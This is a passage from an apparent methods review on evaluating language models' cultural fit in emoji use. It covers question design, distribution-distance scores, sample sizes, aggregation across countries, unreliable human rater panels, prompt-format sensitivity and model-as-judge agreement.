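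The collection of papers by Chakraborty and colleagues is a less reliable guide to work on emoji. They searched mainly one archive of language-technology research for papers with "culture" or "cultural" in the title or abstract. They also left out studies that use language technology to learn about people rather than to test or improve software. This excludes measurements of emoji use such as the Kika study, so a researcher looking for reference data on emoji use would have to search elsewhere.

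### Local questions and translated ones

When Ousidhoum and colleagues added France and other countries to BLEnD, they mostly translated the existing questions and had local people answer them. The French data therefore contains French people's answers to questions that people from other countries thought of. Reusing the questions makes countries easy to compare, but it misses anything that only a French person would think to ask. The original BLEnD had a similar limit, since its researchers removed questions that applied to only one country.

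Translation can also change the question. In English, "Thank you for your help" suits a friend or a manager. A French translator has to choose between the familiar *ton aide* and the formal *votre aide*, which probably affects whether an emoji is appropriate. Bagheri Nezhad warns that translated tests often carry over assumptions from their English originals, and cites a Danish project in which automatically translated data was inadequate for testing cultural knowledge.

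When Lin and colleagues translated the CulturALL questions into English, the best score fell from 44.5% to 36.4%. They suggest that translation loses cultural nuance. But it also removes the original language, which is often the best clue to the country because the questions don't name it. A question in Serbian is very likely about Serbia, but once translated into English it could be about almost anywhere. Adding the country's name to the English version would show how much of the 8-point drop comes from losing that clue.

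Questions written in the local language are not always written by local people. CulturALL's annotators for Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese were Chinese speakers who had studied those languages for 8 to 20 years. The researchers based some of its other questions on posts they found by using Chinese search terms on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. People writing about a foreign country tend to mention what surprised them, which is also how stereotypes form.

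For emoji, it is probably best to use both kinds of question. A shared set of situations, such as birthdays, thanks and apologies, allows comparison between countries. Local writers should adapt these rather than translate them word for word, and should specify the relationship between sender and recipient so that nobody has to guess between *tu* and *vous*. A second set, written from scratch in each country, can cover habits that outsiders would miss. Scores on the second set can't be compared between countries, because French writers, for example, may have written harder questions than Belgian writers did.

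### Multiple choice and open writing

In the extended BLEnD, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 97.4% of the multiple-choice questions about France, but only 67.4% of the short-answer questions in English. The options make the task much easier. The wrong ones are answers from other countries, and BLEnD's original rules excluded multiple-choice versions of questions on which local people didn't agree at all.

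Multiple choice is still useful. In the original BLEnD, countries' average scores on the two formats had a correlation of 0.98 in English, so multiple choice was a good way to find out which countries models knew least about. It was a poor way to find out how often models would be right without options to choose from. Bagheri Nezhad adds that the two formats can lead to different conclusions, partly because fixed options leave out other plausible answers.

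Multiple-choice questions about emoji need wrong options that are hard to rule out. If the choices for France are a heart, a sushi roll, a kangaroo and a maple leaf, a model can find the answer by elimination. Face emoji that are popular everywhere would be better wrong options. For questions about what an emoji means, researchers should first ask local people to explain it in their own words, then build the options from their replies. This would have added "sarcastic" to the options for the smile emoji in China.

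Open-ended writing questions are closer to what users ask for than multiple choice, but the answers are usually hard to mark. One team in the SemEval competition found that people rated its Persian answers 18 percentage points higher than the automatic marking did. Emoji are an exception because a program can count the hearts in a thousand birthday messages without interpreting the text. Writing questions should therefore carry the most weight in an emoji test, with multiple choice used to cover more countries with less effort.

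### Are countries the right unit?

A serious objection is that nationality is a poor way to group people by culture. Many researchers who build such tests agree. Ousidhoum and colleagues say they used national borders for practical reasons, and Lin and colleagues say that age, religion, education and gender cut across their regions. Most datasets in this field don't use countries. In CULTUREMINE, 72.8% of papers use language as the main stand-in for culture, and 22.2% use a country or region. Language is hardly better, since it would put French speakers in Lyon, Montreal and Dakar in one group.

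In BLEnD, on average only 3.2 of the five people from a place gave the most common answer to a question, so a single national answer can leave out a lot of variation. With five people per question, some of them from the same town, nobody can tell whether the other answers reflect a regional habit or a personal one.

Still, users do ask about countries, as when someone with a new colleague in Paris asks how French people write. The answer can be better or worse even if nationality explains only a little of how any one person writes. The objection is stronger for implied context, where the model treats the user's country as relevant without being asked.

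If researchers extend the study to people over 50 and record everyone's age, region and first language as well as nationality, they can regroup the same messages to see how much country matters. Suppose 45% of young people in France send a heart, compared with 40% of young people in Germany and 20% of French people over 50 (these figures are also invented). Age then matters far more than country, and a test with questions about "French people" would reward a model for drawing the wrong distinction. The Belgian comparison already can't rely on national borders alone, because a figure for all of Belgium would mix French speakers with the Dutch-speaking majority.

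## Scoring a model against real usage

Suppose researchers have birthday messages from people in France and from a model given the same task. How often the model chose the same emoji as a person is a poor score, because several emoji can suit the same message and people choose differently among them.

Exact matching can score a caricature higher than an accurate model. In an invented example, French people end the message with a heart 50% of the time, the face with tears of joy 20%, and something else 30%. As before, "something else" counts as a single emoji. A model that reproduced these shares perfectly would match a randomly chosen French person only 38% of the time, the sum of the squared shares. A model that always sent a heart would match 50% of the time.

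### Scoring the meaning instead

*Semantics Preserving Emoji Recommendation with Large Language Models* (Qiu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) scored emoji suggestions by whether they preserved a tweet's meaning. Six models each suggested three emoji for each of 5,039 English tweets. GPT-4o mini then labeled each tweet's sentiment, emotion and stance, and the writer's likely age and gender, once with the original emoji and once with the suggested ones. If a label stayed the same, the suggestion counted as preserving that part of the meaning. GPT-4o scored 79% on this measure, compared with an F1 score of 9% when suggestions had to match the original emoji exactly.

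However, three random emoji scored 73%. A tweet's words mostly determine its labels, so almost any emoji will leave them unchanged. This leaves a very narrow range of scores for telling good emoji choices from random ones.

The score can also reward stereotypes. When the researchers added the writer's presumed age and gender to the prompt, GPT-4o's average rose to nearly 82%. Almost all of the gain came from the age and gender labels rather than from sentiment or emotion. The models had evidently chosen emoji that made the writer's age and gender easier to guess. A French version of this test might reward a croissant emoji because it would help the labelling program identify the writer as French.

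Qiu and colleagues were right that a message can have several good emoji. But they score each message separately, and a national preference exists only as a pattern across many messages.

### Four scores for one example

Comparing whole patterns of use avoids this problem. In the table below, which also uses invented figures, the first model's writing for France matches the worldwide figures exactly. The other two models show what a score can miss.

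| | Hearts | Tears of joy | Other | Total variation distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Heart difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in France | 50% | 20% | 30% | | | |
| People worldwide | 20% | 50% | 30% | | | |
| The model, for France | 25% | 45% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.066 bits | 17% |
| A model that ignores the country | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.096 bits | 0% |
| A model that exaggerates | 75% | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.060 bits | 183% |

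**Overlap of the top ten** is the fraction of people's ten most used emoji that are also among the model's ten most used. It is easy to understand and needs only rankings, which is all that many published tallies provide. But it ignores the shares and the order, so all three models in the table would get a perfect score for using the same emoji as the French. A variant called rank-biased overlap gives more weight to agreement near the top of the list. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* used it on the 100 most common emoji in tweets about finance, and found an overlap of 0.45 between English and Spanish and 0.25 between English and Japanese.

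**Total variation distance** compares the shares themselves:

TV = ½ Σ |p − q|

Here p is an emoji's share among people, q is its share in the model's messages, and the sum runs over all emoji. For the model writing for France, the distance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25 + 0) = 0.25. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) explains this distance as the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two patterns to match. For France, a quarter of the model's emoji would have to change, all of them from tears of joy to hearts.

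The distance doesn't show the direction of an error. The model that exaggerates also scores 0.25, although it sends too many hearts instead of too few. The distance also depends on how finely researchers divide up the emoji. "Other" is 30% for both the French and the first model, so it adds nothing to the distance. If the French 30% were all kisses and the model's were all croissants, the distance would be 0.55. Separating every emoji creates another problem, because swapping a red heart for a pink one then counts as much as swapping it for a skull. It makes sense to report the distance both with the hearts grouped together and with every emoji separate.

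**Jensen-Shannon divergence** compares each pattern with the average of the two, m = (p + q) / 2:

JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The divergence is 0 for identical patterns and 1 bit for patterns with no emoji in common. It is the average amount of information that a randomly drawn emoji provides about whether it came from the French messages or the model's, when both sources are equally likely. Here that is only 0.066 bits, compared with the 1 bit needed to know the source for certain.

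Jensen-Shannon divergence is worth reporting alongside total variation mainly because it penalises a model more heavily for omitting an emoji that a minority favours. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives an example in which people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is just 0.10, although the model has dropped an answer that one person in ten gives. A second model that predicted 60%, 30% and 10% would have the same distance, but its divergence would be only 0.010 bits, compared with 0.057 for the first.

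Its values are harder to interpret, and researchers report them in different ways. Some use natural logarithms, which turn 0.066 into 0.046. Others report the square root, 0.26, and call it the Jensen-Shannon distance. *Cross-Cultural Transfer* reports distances, so its 0.51 between English and Japanese can't be compared directly with a divergence.

**The share of the national difference recovered** asks how much of what sets France apart appears in the model's messages:

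recovered = (model's share for France − model's world share) / (French share − world share)

For hearts this is (25% − 20%) / (50% − 20%), or one sixth. It is the only score in the table that distinguishes the model that understates how distinctive France is from the one that exaggerates it. It is similar to the compression measure used for everyday norms, but it covers one emoji in one country instead of the spread across many countries.

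As with compression, a model can get a perfect score with wrong figures, such as 40% hearts in France and 10% worldwide. The score is also useless when the real difference is small. If the French sent hearts only one percentage point more often than everyone else, a two-point error in the model's French figure would change the score by 200 percentage points. The score should therefore be used only for differences that the human data clearly establish.

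### What counts as a good score

A distance of 0.25 is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the invented example, the model that ignores the country scores 0.30, so naming France reduces the distance by only a sixth.

A different baseline can change the verdict completely. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 sets of survey and experimental data and tested how well 45 models predicted the distribution of people's answers. Their score is essentially

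S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, equal shares))

A model scores 100 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than giving every option an equal share. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

The model writing for France would score −50 by this formula, because equal shares of 33% are only 0.17 away from French usage. Equal shares are often a fair guess with three options, but nearly any model would beat them with all 3,953 official emoji. The worldwide pattern is a better baseline for national preferences, because the test is meant to show whether the model has learned anything beyond it.

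Models have trouble beating that kind of baseline. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra and several open models answer four questions from the World Values Survey as members of up to 687 groups, defined by country, age, sex, education and other traits. They compared the models with a simple rule that gave every group the same average answer. The rule was at least as accurate in 157 of 164 combinations of model version, question and method. The comparison slightly favors the rule, because it used the survey's own average, which the models had to guess. But the rule contains no differences between groups, so a high accuracy score doesn't require knowing them. The median accuracy was 0.83 out of 1, while the median score for identifying which groups resemble each other was 0.06.

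Stronger models that are given the average do somewhat better. Imam gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 the national answers to European opinion surveys and had them estimate the answers of particular groups. Their total variation distance was about 0.06 on 400 group results, while repeating the national answer for every group gave 0.07 on the full set of surveys. The models' accuracy on the direction of a group's difference is more informative. They got it right about 80% of the time, with an unchanged national figure counted as half right.

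Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, show that an ordinary distance measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, barely reflects the loss of differences between countries. They replaced each country's pattern of real survey answers with the average of all the countries. The resulting divergence was only 9% of the tested models' typical error on questions about values, and 2% on questions about personality. A model could therefore erase every national difference and still score well compared with other models.

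This happened with real models too. Chae and colleagues tried three ways of describing simulated respondents to four open models. Detailed personal profiles gave the lowest divergence from people's answers in six of eight tests, but preserved just 14% to 59% of the divergence between countries. Prompts that gave only the country produced 184% to 501% of it. These percentages overstate the distortion because divergence grows roughly with the square of a difference, so at 400%, differences are about twice as large as they should be. Country-only prompts probably exaggerate differences because simulated respondents from the same country tend to give the same answer. When the model's most likely answer changes from one country to the next, nearly all the respondents' answers change too.

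Researchers can also measure whether naming the country helps. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* takes the distance before the prompt names a country and subtracts the distance after. If the model in the example follows the worldwide pattern by default, naming France improves its score by 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. The study separately reports how much the model's answers change, since a prompt can change them a great deal without bringing them closer to people's.

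### How many outputs a test needs

A model's share of hearts is an estimate, like a poll result. With n independent outputs and a true share p, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a share of 50% and 100 outputs, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 100), or about 10 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points requires about 400 outputs, and reducing it to 1 point requires nearly 10,000.

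Small samples make estimates of the share of a difference recovered especially imprecise. With 100 outputs, the model's 25% for France could easily be anything from 17% to 33%. Even if the worldwide figure is exact, the model might have recovered 45% of the heart difference or moved slightly in the wrong direction. With 1,000 outputs, the share recovered ranges from about 8% to 26%, enough to conclude that the model recovers some of the difference but not much.

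Chance also nearly always makes distances larger. A model that followed French usage perfectly would still score a total variation distance of about 0.05 with 100 outputs, because its sample wouldn't contain exactly 50 hearts. The effect grows with the number of emoji. With 100 equally common emoji, a perfect model would score about 0.37 with 100 outputs, because many emoji would be missing from the sample by chance.

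Researchers can estimate this effect by comparing people with people. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) draws two samples from the same human answers and measures the distance between them, which shows how much distance chance alone produces. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) makes a similar comparison for the labels that people and models gave to political speeches. The total variation distance between GPT-5's labels and people's was 0.57, only somewhat larger than the 0.45 between different people's labels. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) estimates the uncertainty of a distance with the bootstrap, in which a program redraws the sample many times and recalculates the distance each time.

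The formula for the margin of error assumes that outputs are independent, as messages from separate conversations are. Messages from the same conversation aren't independent, because the model's input includes the earlier ones and it may vary or repeat them. At a temperature of zero, a hundred runs may all produce the same message.

More runs of the same prompt also can't replace more prompts. Suppose a test has ten birthday prompts, and the model's share of hearts varies between them with a standard deviation of 15 points. Even with a million outputs per prompt, the average is uncertain by at least 9 points as an estimate for birthday messages in general. Imam's margins of error allow for this by resampling whole questions instead of single answers.

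The human figures also have a margin of error. With 300 French participants, it is nearly 6 points for a share of 50%, and collecting more model outputs will not reduce it.

### Averages over countries

A test of many countries has to combine their scores somehow, and an average can hide a country where the model fails completely. In this invented example, the scores are the share of each country's national difference that two models recover:

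| | Share of users | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Country B | 15% | 90% | 60% |
| Country C | 5% | 0% | 60% |
| Equal weight | | 60% | 60% |
| Weighted by users | | 85.5% | 60% |
| Worst country | | 0% | 60% |

Model 1 represents people in country C as writing exactly like everyone else. The two models tie when all countries are weighted equally. Model 1 looks much better than Model 2 when countries are weighted by number of users, because hardly anyone lives in country C. Only the score for the worst country shows that Model 1 fails there.

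The right average depends on the claim. A company that wants to know how well its model serves a typical user should weight each country by its number of users. Someone who claims that a model covers many cultures should weight countries equally and also report the lowest country score. Equal weights still favor regions with more countries in the test, so an average over twenty European countries and two African ones mostly measures performance on Europe.

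The worst result is also the most sensitive to chance. Suppose a model has the share of hearts exactly right, at 50%, in each of 50 countries, and researchers collect 100 outputs per country. The worst country will typically appear about 12 points off by chance alone. Researchers should test that country again with new outputs before publishing its result as the worst.

In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately and how evenly nine older open models represent values in 59 countries. They defined accuracy as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and unevenness as the standard deviation of accuracy across countries divided by the mean. GLM-4-9B had the highest average accuracy, at 0.74, but ChatGLM3-6B was the most even.

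Jian and colleagues warn that a model can appear equal by being poor everywhere, so they report accuracy as well. Judging from their combined score, ChatGLM3-6B, the more even model, had an average accuracy of only about 0.68. A country one standard deviation below GLM-4-9B's average would still get 0.70, so most countries were probably better off with GLM-4-9B.

A national figure is also an average, so it can hide errors about groups within the country. *Pluralistic Alignment* describes two groups of equal size, one choosing an answer 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates matches the overall 50% but has a distance of 0.6 for each group. This error is likely with the smile emoji in China, where a model could get the national share of sarcastic readings right but attribute them to people over 40 instead of younger people.

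### Matching a population or serving one user

All of these scores measure how closely a model matches French usage, which is the right target for only some purposes. A researcher who has a model play 1,000 French users wants about 500 of them to send a heart. But a person in Lyon who asks for one birthday message doesn't want the model to decide at random whether to include a heart.

As with Group F, a share of 50% may mean that half of users always send a heart and the other half never do. A model that follows each user's habit then has a total variation distance of 0, and so does one that adds a heart at random half the time. But the first suits every user, while the second suits only half of them on any occasion. A model that always adds a heart also suits half, although its distance is 0.5. The distance therefore doesn't measure how well a model serves individuals, and finding out whether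 a particular heart was welcome requires human ratings.

Hu and colleagues' results suggest that post-training favours producing a single reply over representing the range of replies in a population. Across 13 base models and their post-trained versions, post-training improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but made them worse on the questions that divided people most. This is a serious fault in a model used to simulate a population, but less so in an assistant, which has to settle on one message.

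Scoring a model's messages as a group can reveal when it gives everyone the same acceptable reply, which judging messages one at a time misses. To test for this, researchers could give a model the past messages of many French users and have it write each user's next message. They could then compare the full set of generated messages with French usage, and each message with the habits of the user it was written for.

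## Human raters and unstable results

Researchers usually test whether a model's emoji seem natural to readers by having a few native speakers rate its messages. *Two Emojis of Difference* shows how unreliable such ratings can be. It ranked eight models on its own test, then reanalysed the data and concluded that the ranking meant very little.

The eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4 Fast, used one to five emoji to summarise the emotion in each of 17,100 sentences. The sentences were in Bangla, English and Hindi, but the human ratings cover only Bangla. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated every model's emoji for the same 290 sentences from 1 to 5, according to how well they captured the emotion, which produced 6,960 ratings. Gemma 3 27B had the highest average, 3.67, and Grok 4 Fast had the lowest, 3.33.

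### Three raters, three rankings

The raters hardly agreed. The correlation between any two of them was 0.17 or 0.18. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.014, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Alpha is so low partly because one rater was more generous, averaging 4.35 while the others averaged 2.86 and 3.31. Generosity alone doesn't distort a ranking when every rater scores every model. The bigger problem is that the raters preferred different models. When the researchers left out one rater, Claude 3 Haiku rose from third place to first. Without another, it fell to last and Mistral Large came first. Gemma stayed first without the remaining rater, so the abstract's claim that the winner changes whichever rater is left out is slightly too strong.

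### Why 19 differences became none

Eight models make 28 pairs. One standard analysis of the ratings found a significant difference in 19 of those pairs, and another found none. An invented example with two models shows how this can happen:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's lead over model B | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

The uncertainty in model A's average lead depends on whether the claim is about these three raters or Bangla speakers in general. For these three raters, the uncertainty comes mainly from which sentences they saw. With 290 sentences, it might be only 0.07 points either way, so a lead of 0.1 would be significant. For Bangla speakers in general, there are only three observations, one per rater, and they differ so much that the average lead is uncertain by about 1.2 points either way. The next three raters could easily prefer model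 B.

Readers of a ranking usually want to know what people in general prefer, so the second analysis is the right one. In the real data, all three raters preferred the same model in only 5 of the 28 pairs. If they had chosen at random, we would expect them to agree on 7. The models may still differ in quality, because with three raters this analysis can detect only large or very consistent differences.

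Rating more sentences wouldn't have helped much. The researchers estimated the reliability of the ranking as

G = M / (M + D/r + S/n + E/(r × n))

where r is the number of raters and n the number of sentences. M measures how much the models really differ, D how much raters disagree about which models are better, S how much each model's quality varies from sentence to sentence, and E the remaining noise. More sentences shrink the last two terms but leave D/r as it is. The study's G was 0.34. Reaching the usual standard of 0.8 would take 27 raters, and 0.9 would take 70. With three raters, no number of sentences would be enough.

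Even 27 raters is probably too few, because the calculation uses the observed gaps between the models as if they were the true gaps. Disagreement among the raters could have produced gaps that large on its own. If the true gaps are smaller, a reliable ranking would need more raters, and if the models don't differ at all, no number of raters would be enough.

Other studies suggest using larger panels of raters. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used real ratings of online comments to simulate comparisons between models. When they accounted for the same people having rated whole batches of comments, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of their eight measures. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) found that rankings of Indian-language speech systems stabilised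 only with 100 to 200 raters, and that adding sentences after that helped little.

### More emoji, higher ratings

The Bangla speakers' ratings also rose with the number of emoji. Grok averaged 2.6 per sentence and Gemma nearly 5, and such differences account for 79% of the variation between the models' average ratings. Each extra emoji went with a rating 0.16 points higher, so two extra emoji would correspond to almost the whole gap between first and last place. Most of this effect came from one rater, who gave 0.33 points more per emoji. Another gave 0.09 more, and the third showed no clear preference.

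To remove the effect, the researchers compared two models only where both had written the same number of emoji for the same sentence. Across 2,599 such comparisons, Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from sixth place to first and Grok from last to fourth. Gemma slipped only to second, so "reshuffle" would be more accurate than "reversal", the researchers' description. The new order comes from the same three raters, so it is no more reliable as a guide to what other Bangla speakers would prefer.

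Five emoji can express a mixed feeling better than two, so raters who prefer more emoji aren't necessarily mistaken. Their preference is still a problem in a test of national usage, because the number of emoji people send is itself a convention. Models that imitated people on X used far too many, and a panel that rewards quantity would rank such models highly. But comparing only messages of equal length hides a real difference between the models. Researchers should report results with and without matching messages for length, along with the number of emoji that local people use.

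### Recovering the emotion from the emoji

As an alternative to ratings, *Two Emojis of Difference* proposes testing whether the emoji preserve the sentence's emotion. The sentences came from three collections that already had emotion labels. The researchers kept those with exactly one label, if it was one of the five that all three collections used: anger, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. For each model and language, they trained a simple classifier on four-fifths of the sentences to predict the emotion from the emoji alone, then tested it on the remaining fifth. The score is the classifier's F1, averaged over the five emotions so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

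In Bangla, the scores ranged from 0.56 for DeepSeek to 0.66 for Gemini, compared with 0.09 for always guessing the most common emotion. Scores were 0.52 to 0.59 in English and 0.38 to 0.46 in Hindi, but the collections' labels differ too much for a fair comparison between languages. Repeating the calculation with different random splits changed the scores by about 0.003.

That makes the method far more repeatable than the ratings, but the program learns whatever pattern of emoji use each model has, so it measures consistency rather than cultural fit. A model that marked every sad sentence with a pineapple and every happy one with a ladder would get a perfect score, although no Bangla speaker would understand it. The researchers acknowledge that consistent but culturally inappropriate emoji would score well.

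The score can also penalise natural usage. People send the loudly crying face both when they are sad and when they are laughing, so a model that did the same would make the emotion harder to recover. A better version would train the program on emoji that Bangla speakers had chosen for the same sentences, then apply it to the models' emoji. A high score would then mean the models use emoji for roughly the same emotions as local people. Readers would still have to judge whether a message sounds natural.

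### The same emoji in three languages

The researchers also trained the program on a model's emoji for one language and tested it on those for another language. The score fell by 0.25 on average, although more than 99.7% of the emoji in the second language had also appeared in the first. They concluded that models use the same emoji to mean different things in different languages.

This may be right, but the three collections weren't translations of each other. If the sad sentences in one collection were mostly about deaths and those in another mostly about lost football matches, a model might write doves for the first and footballs for the second. A program trained on the doves would then fail on the footballs, even if the model used both emoji the same way in every language. The collections also followed different labelling rules, so "surprise" in one may not match "surprise" in another.

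The researchers raise this objection elsewhere in the paper, against comparing languages using numerical representations of the sentences, but they don't apply it to their emoji result. Translating one set of sentences into all three languages and repeating the test would largely settle whether it applies there too. If a difference remained, it would still need checking against people, because a model can use emoji differently in Bangla and English without following Bangla speakers' habits.

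### When the format changes the answer

Tests without human raters can be unstable too. Many studies of cultural alignment, meaning how closely a model's stated values match those of people in a particular country, put survey questions to the model. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much the question format matters. They gave 180 questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, and compared the answers with those of people in 15 countries. They also reversed the order of the options, or had the models reply with an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries. A researcher who tried only one format could easily have matched the model to the wrong country.

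In a second experiment, the models judged job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Khan and colleagues varied four things:

- whether the model compared two letters or rated each one separately
- whether the scale had four, five or six points
- whether the model played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach
- whether it had to give reasons

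Each change significantly affected the ratings on three to five of the six cultural dimensions.

Some of these changes are less trivial than the researchers suggest, since a career coach may reasonably judge a letter differently from a hiring manager. People's survey answers also depend on format, and nobody gave people the altered versions, so the experiments don't show that models are less stable than people. They are still good evidence against treating a result from one format as a fixed property of a model.

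Leaving out an answer option can affect results even more than the order. Earlier in 2025, a team led by Mantas Mazeika used forced-choice questions and reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o similar questions about 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, it again favoured some countries. When they added "No preference", GPT-4o chose it every time.

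There seems to be no published reply to this experiment, but Mazeika answered similar criticism in online comments, writing that the ranking of countries describes only the experiments the team ran. Forced choices can still be informative. Someone with no preference who has to choose will pick at random or keep taking the first option, and asking in both orders cancels that out. Khan and colleagues asked in both orders and still found a preference, so GPT-4o had some consistent leaning when it was forced to choose. That doesn't show how it would act if it could decline to choose. Similarly, users may never see a national difference in emoji use that appears only when the prompt demands an emoji.

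Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, separated the instability caused by repeating the same prompt from that caused by rewording it. They asked 12 models ten questions about values. For each model and question, they divided the total variation from both sources by how much the models differed from one another. In 49 of 117 cases the result exceeded 1, so a single answer often couldn't distinguish one model from the rest. Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of national values, about as far as some countries are from each other, but barely moved another.

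Rewording changed the models' exact positions on the map, but all ten that answered enough questions to be placed landed in the same half, the one associated with self-expression. Similarly, a test of emoji use might reliably show that a model underuses hearts for France without showing whether it recovers 20% or 40% of the difference.

### Can models replace local raters?

Hiring 27 or more raters in every country is expensive, so many researchers have a model judge the answers instead. This works fairly well when the judge has something definite to check. In the study of customs by Arif and colleagues, the two model judges only had to compare advice with a written norm, and human raters agreed with them 86% to 87% of the time. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), model judges marked answers to riddles from many communities and agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but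 agreement was much lower for Swahili than for Catalan. These judges also accepted too many answers from the strongest models, including 9% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected.

Model judges do worse when they have to notice that something is wrong. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked errors in stories, ideas and advice written by models. One story used the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although many Indonesians associate it with funerals. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 of 0.51 at finding the errors. The six best judges caught 38% to 69% of factual errors about a culture, but only 19% to 31% of cases where a reply left out essential context. The study gives no comparable score for a single native speaker, so 0.51 may be closer to human performance than it looks. The gap between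 the types of error is more informative, because a misplaced emoji is more like the jasmine example than a factual error.

How closely model judges match local people also varies between communities. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 19 people from five African communities score illustrated stories from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted their culture. Five model judges, including GPT-5.5, scored the same stories. Their scores correlated with local people's at 0.82 to 0.89 for the Luo of Kenya, but at only 0.26 to 0.40 for the AmaXhosa of South Africa. Local people gave the Xichangana stories, set in Mozambique, an average of 24.5, and the judges scored them 35 to 45 points higher. One local rater complained that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian. A judge that treats Brazilian Portuguese as the default would miss this, but the researchers didn't test whether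 that explains the high scores.

Model judges may fail where local people disagree among themselves. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) had 60 people in 12 countries and four models judge whether a chatbot's replies showed problems such as stereotyping. The models agreed most with the local majority in countries where the raters agreed most with each other, which gives this explanation some support. But disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because the AmaXhosa raters in the African study agreed with each other about as well as the Luo raters did.

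Model judges also share some of the weaknesses of small panels. In *CURE* (2025), a judge's scores correlated with trained raters' scores at 0.72 to 0.81, but about a quarter of the 78 largest disagreements involved confusing length with logical consistency. Running a judge many times also doesn't produce a varied panel. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) found that GPT-4o's average ratings of emotional pictures closely matched people's, but its ratings varied less across 20 runs than people's did.

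None of these studies tested whether judges can tell if an emoji suits a particular country. For now, it makes sense to have a program count the emoji and a model check interpretations against meanings that local people have supplied. Local readers should decide whether a message sounds natural.

### What a credible result should report

Suppose a study claims that one model writes more natural birthday messages for French readers than another. Alongside control prompts and the distance from measured French usage, it should report the following:

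| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| How many raters took part, their ages and regions, and whether each rated both models | Three students from one city can't speak for France |
| Each rater's preference, and the result with each rater left out | An average can hide opposite preferences |
| A margin of error that allows for different raters as well as different messages | Otherwise the result applies only to the people on the panel |
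| The number of emoji per message, and a comparison of messages with equal numbers | Raters may be rewarding quantity |
| Ratings of messages by French people, mixed in without labels | These show what score a model can realistically reach |
| Results for every wording and answer format, including one that allows no emoji | A single format may produce the difference |
| Any model judge's agreement with local raters, country by country | A judge that works for one country may fail for another |
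| The model version, date and temperature | Others need these to repeat the test |

A small pilot in which every rater scores every model gives a first estimate of how many raters the full study needs. Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their plans before they start and have someone try to overturn the result. Registration matters here because researchers using several wordings, scales and ways of counting emoji could otherwise pick a favourable result afterwards.
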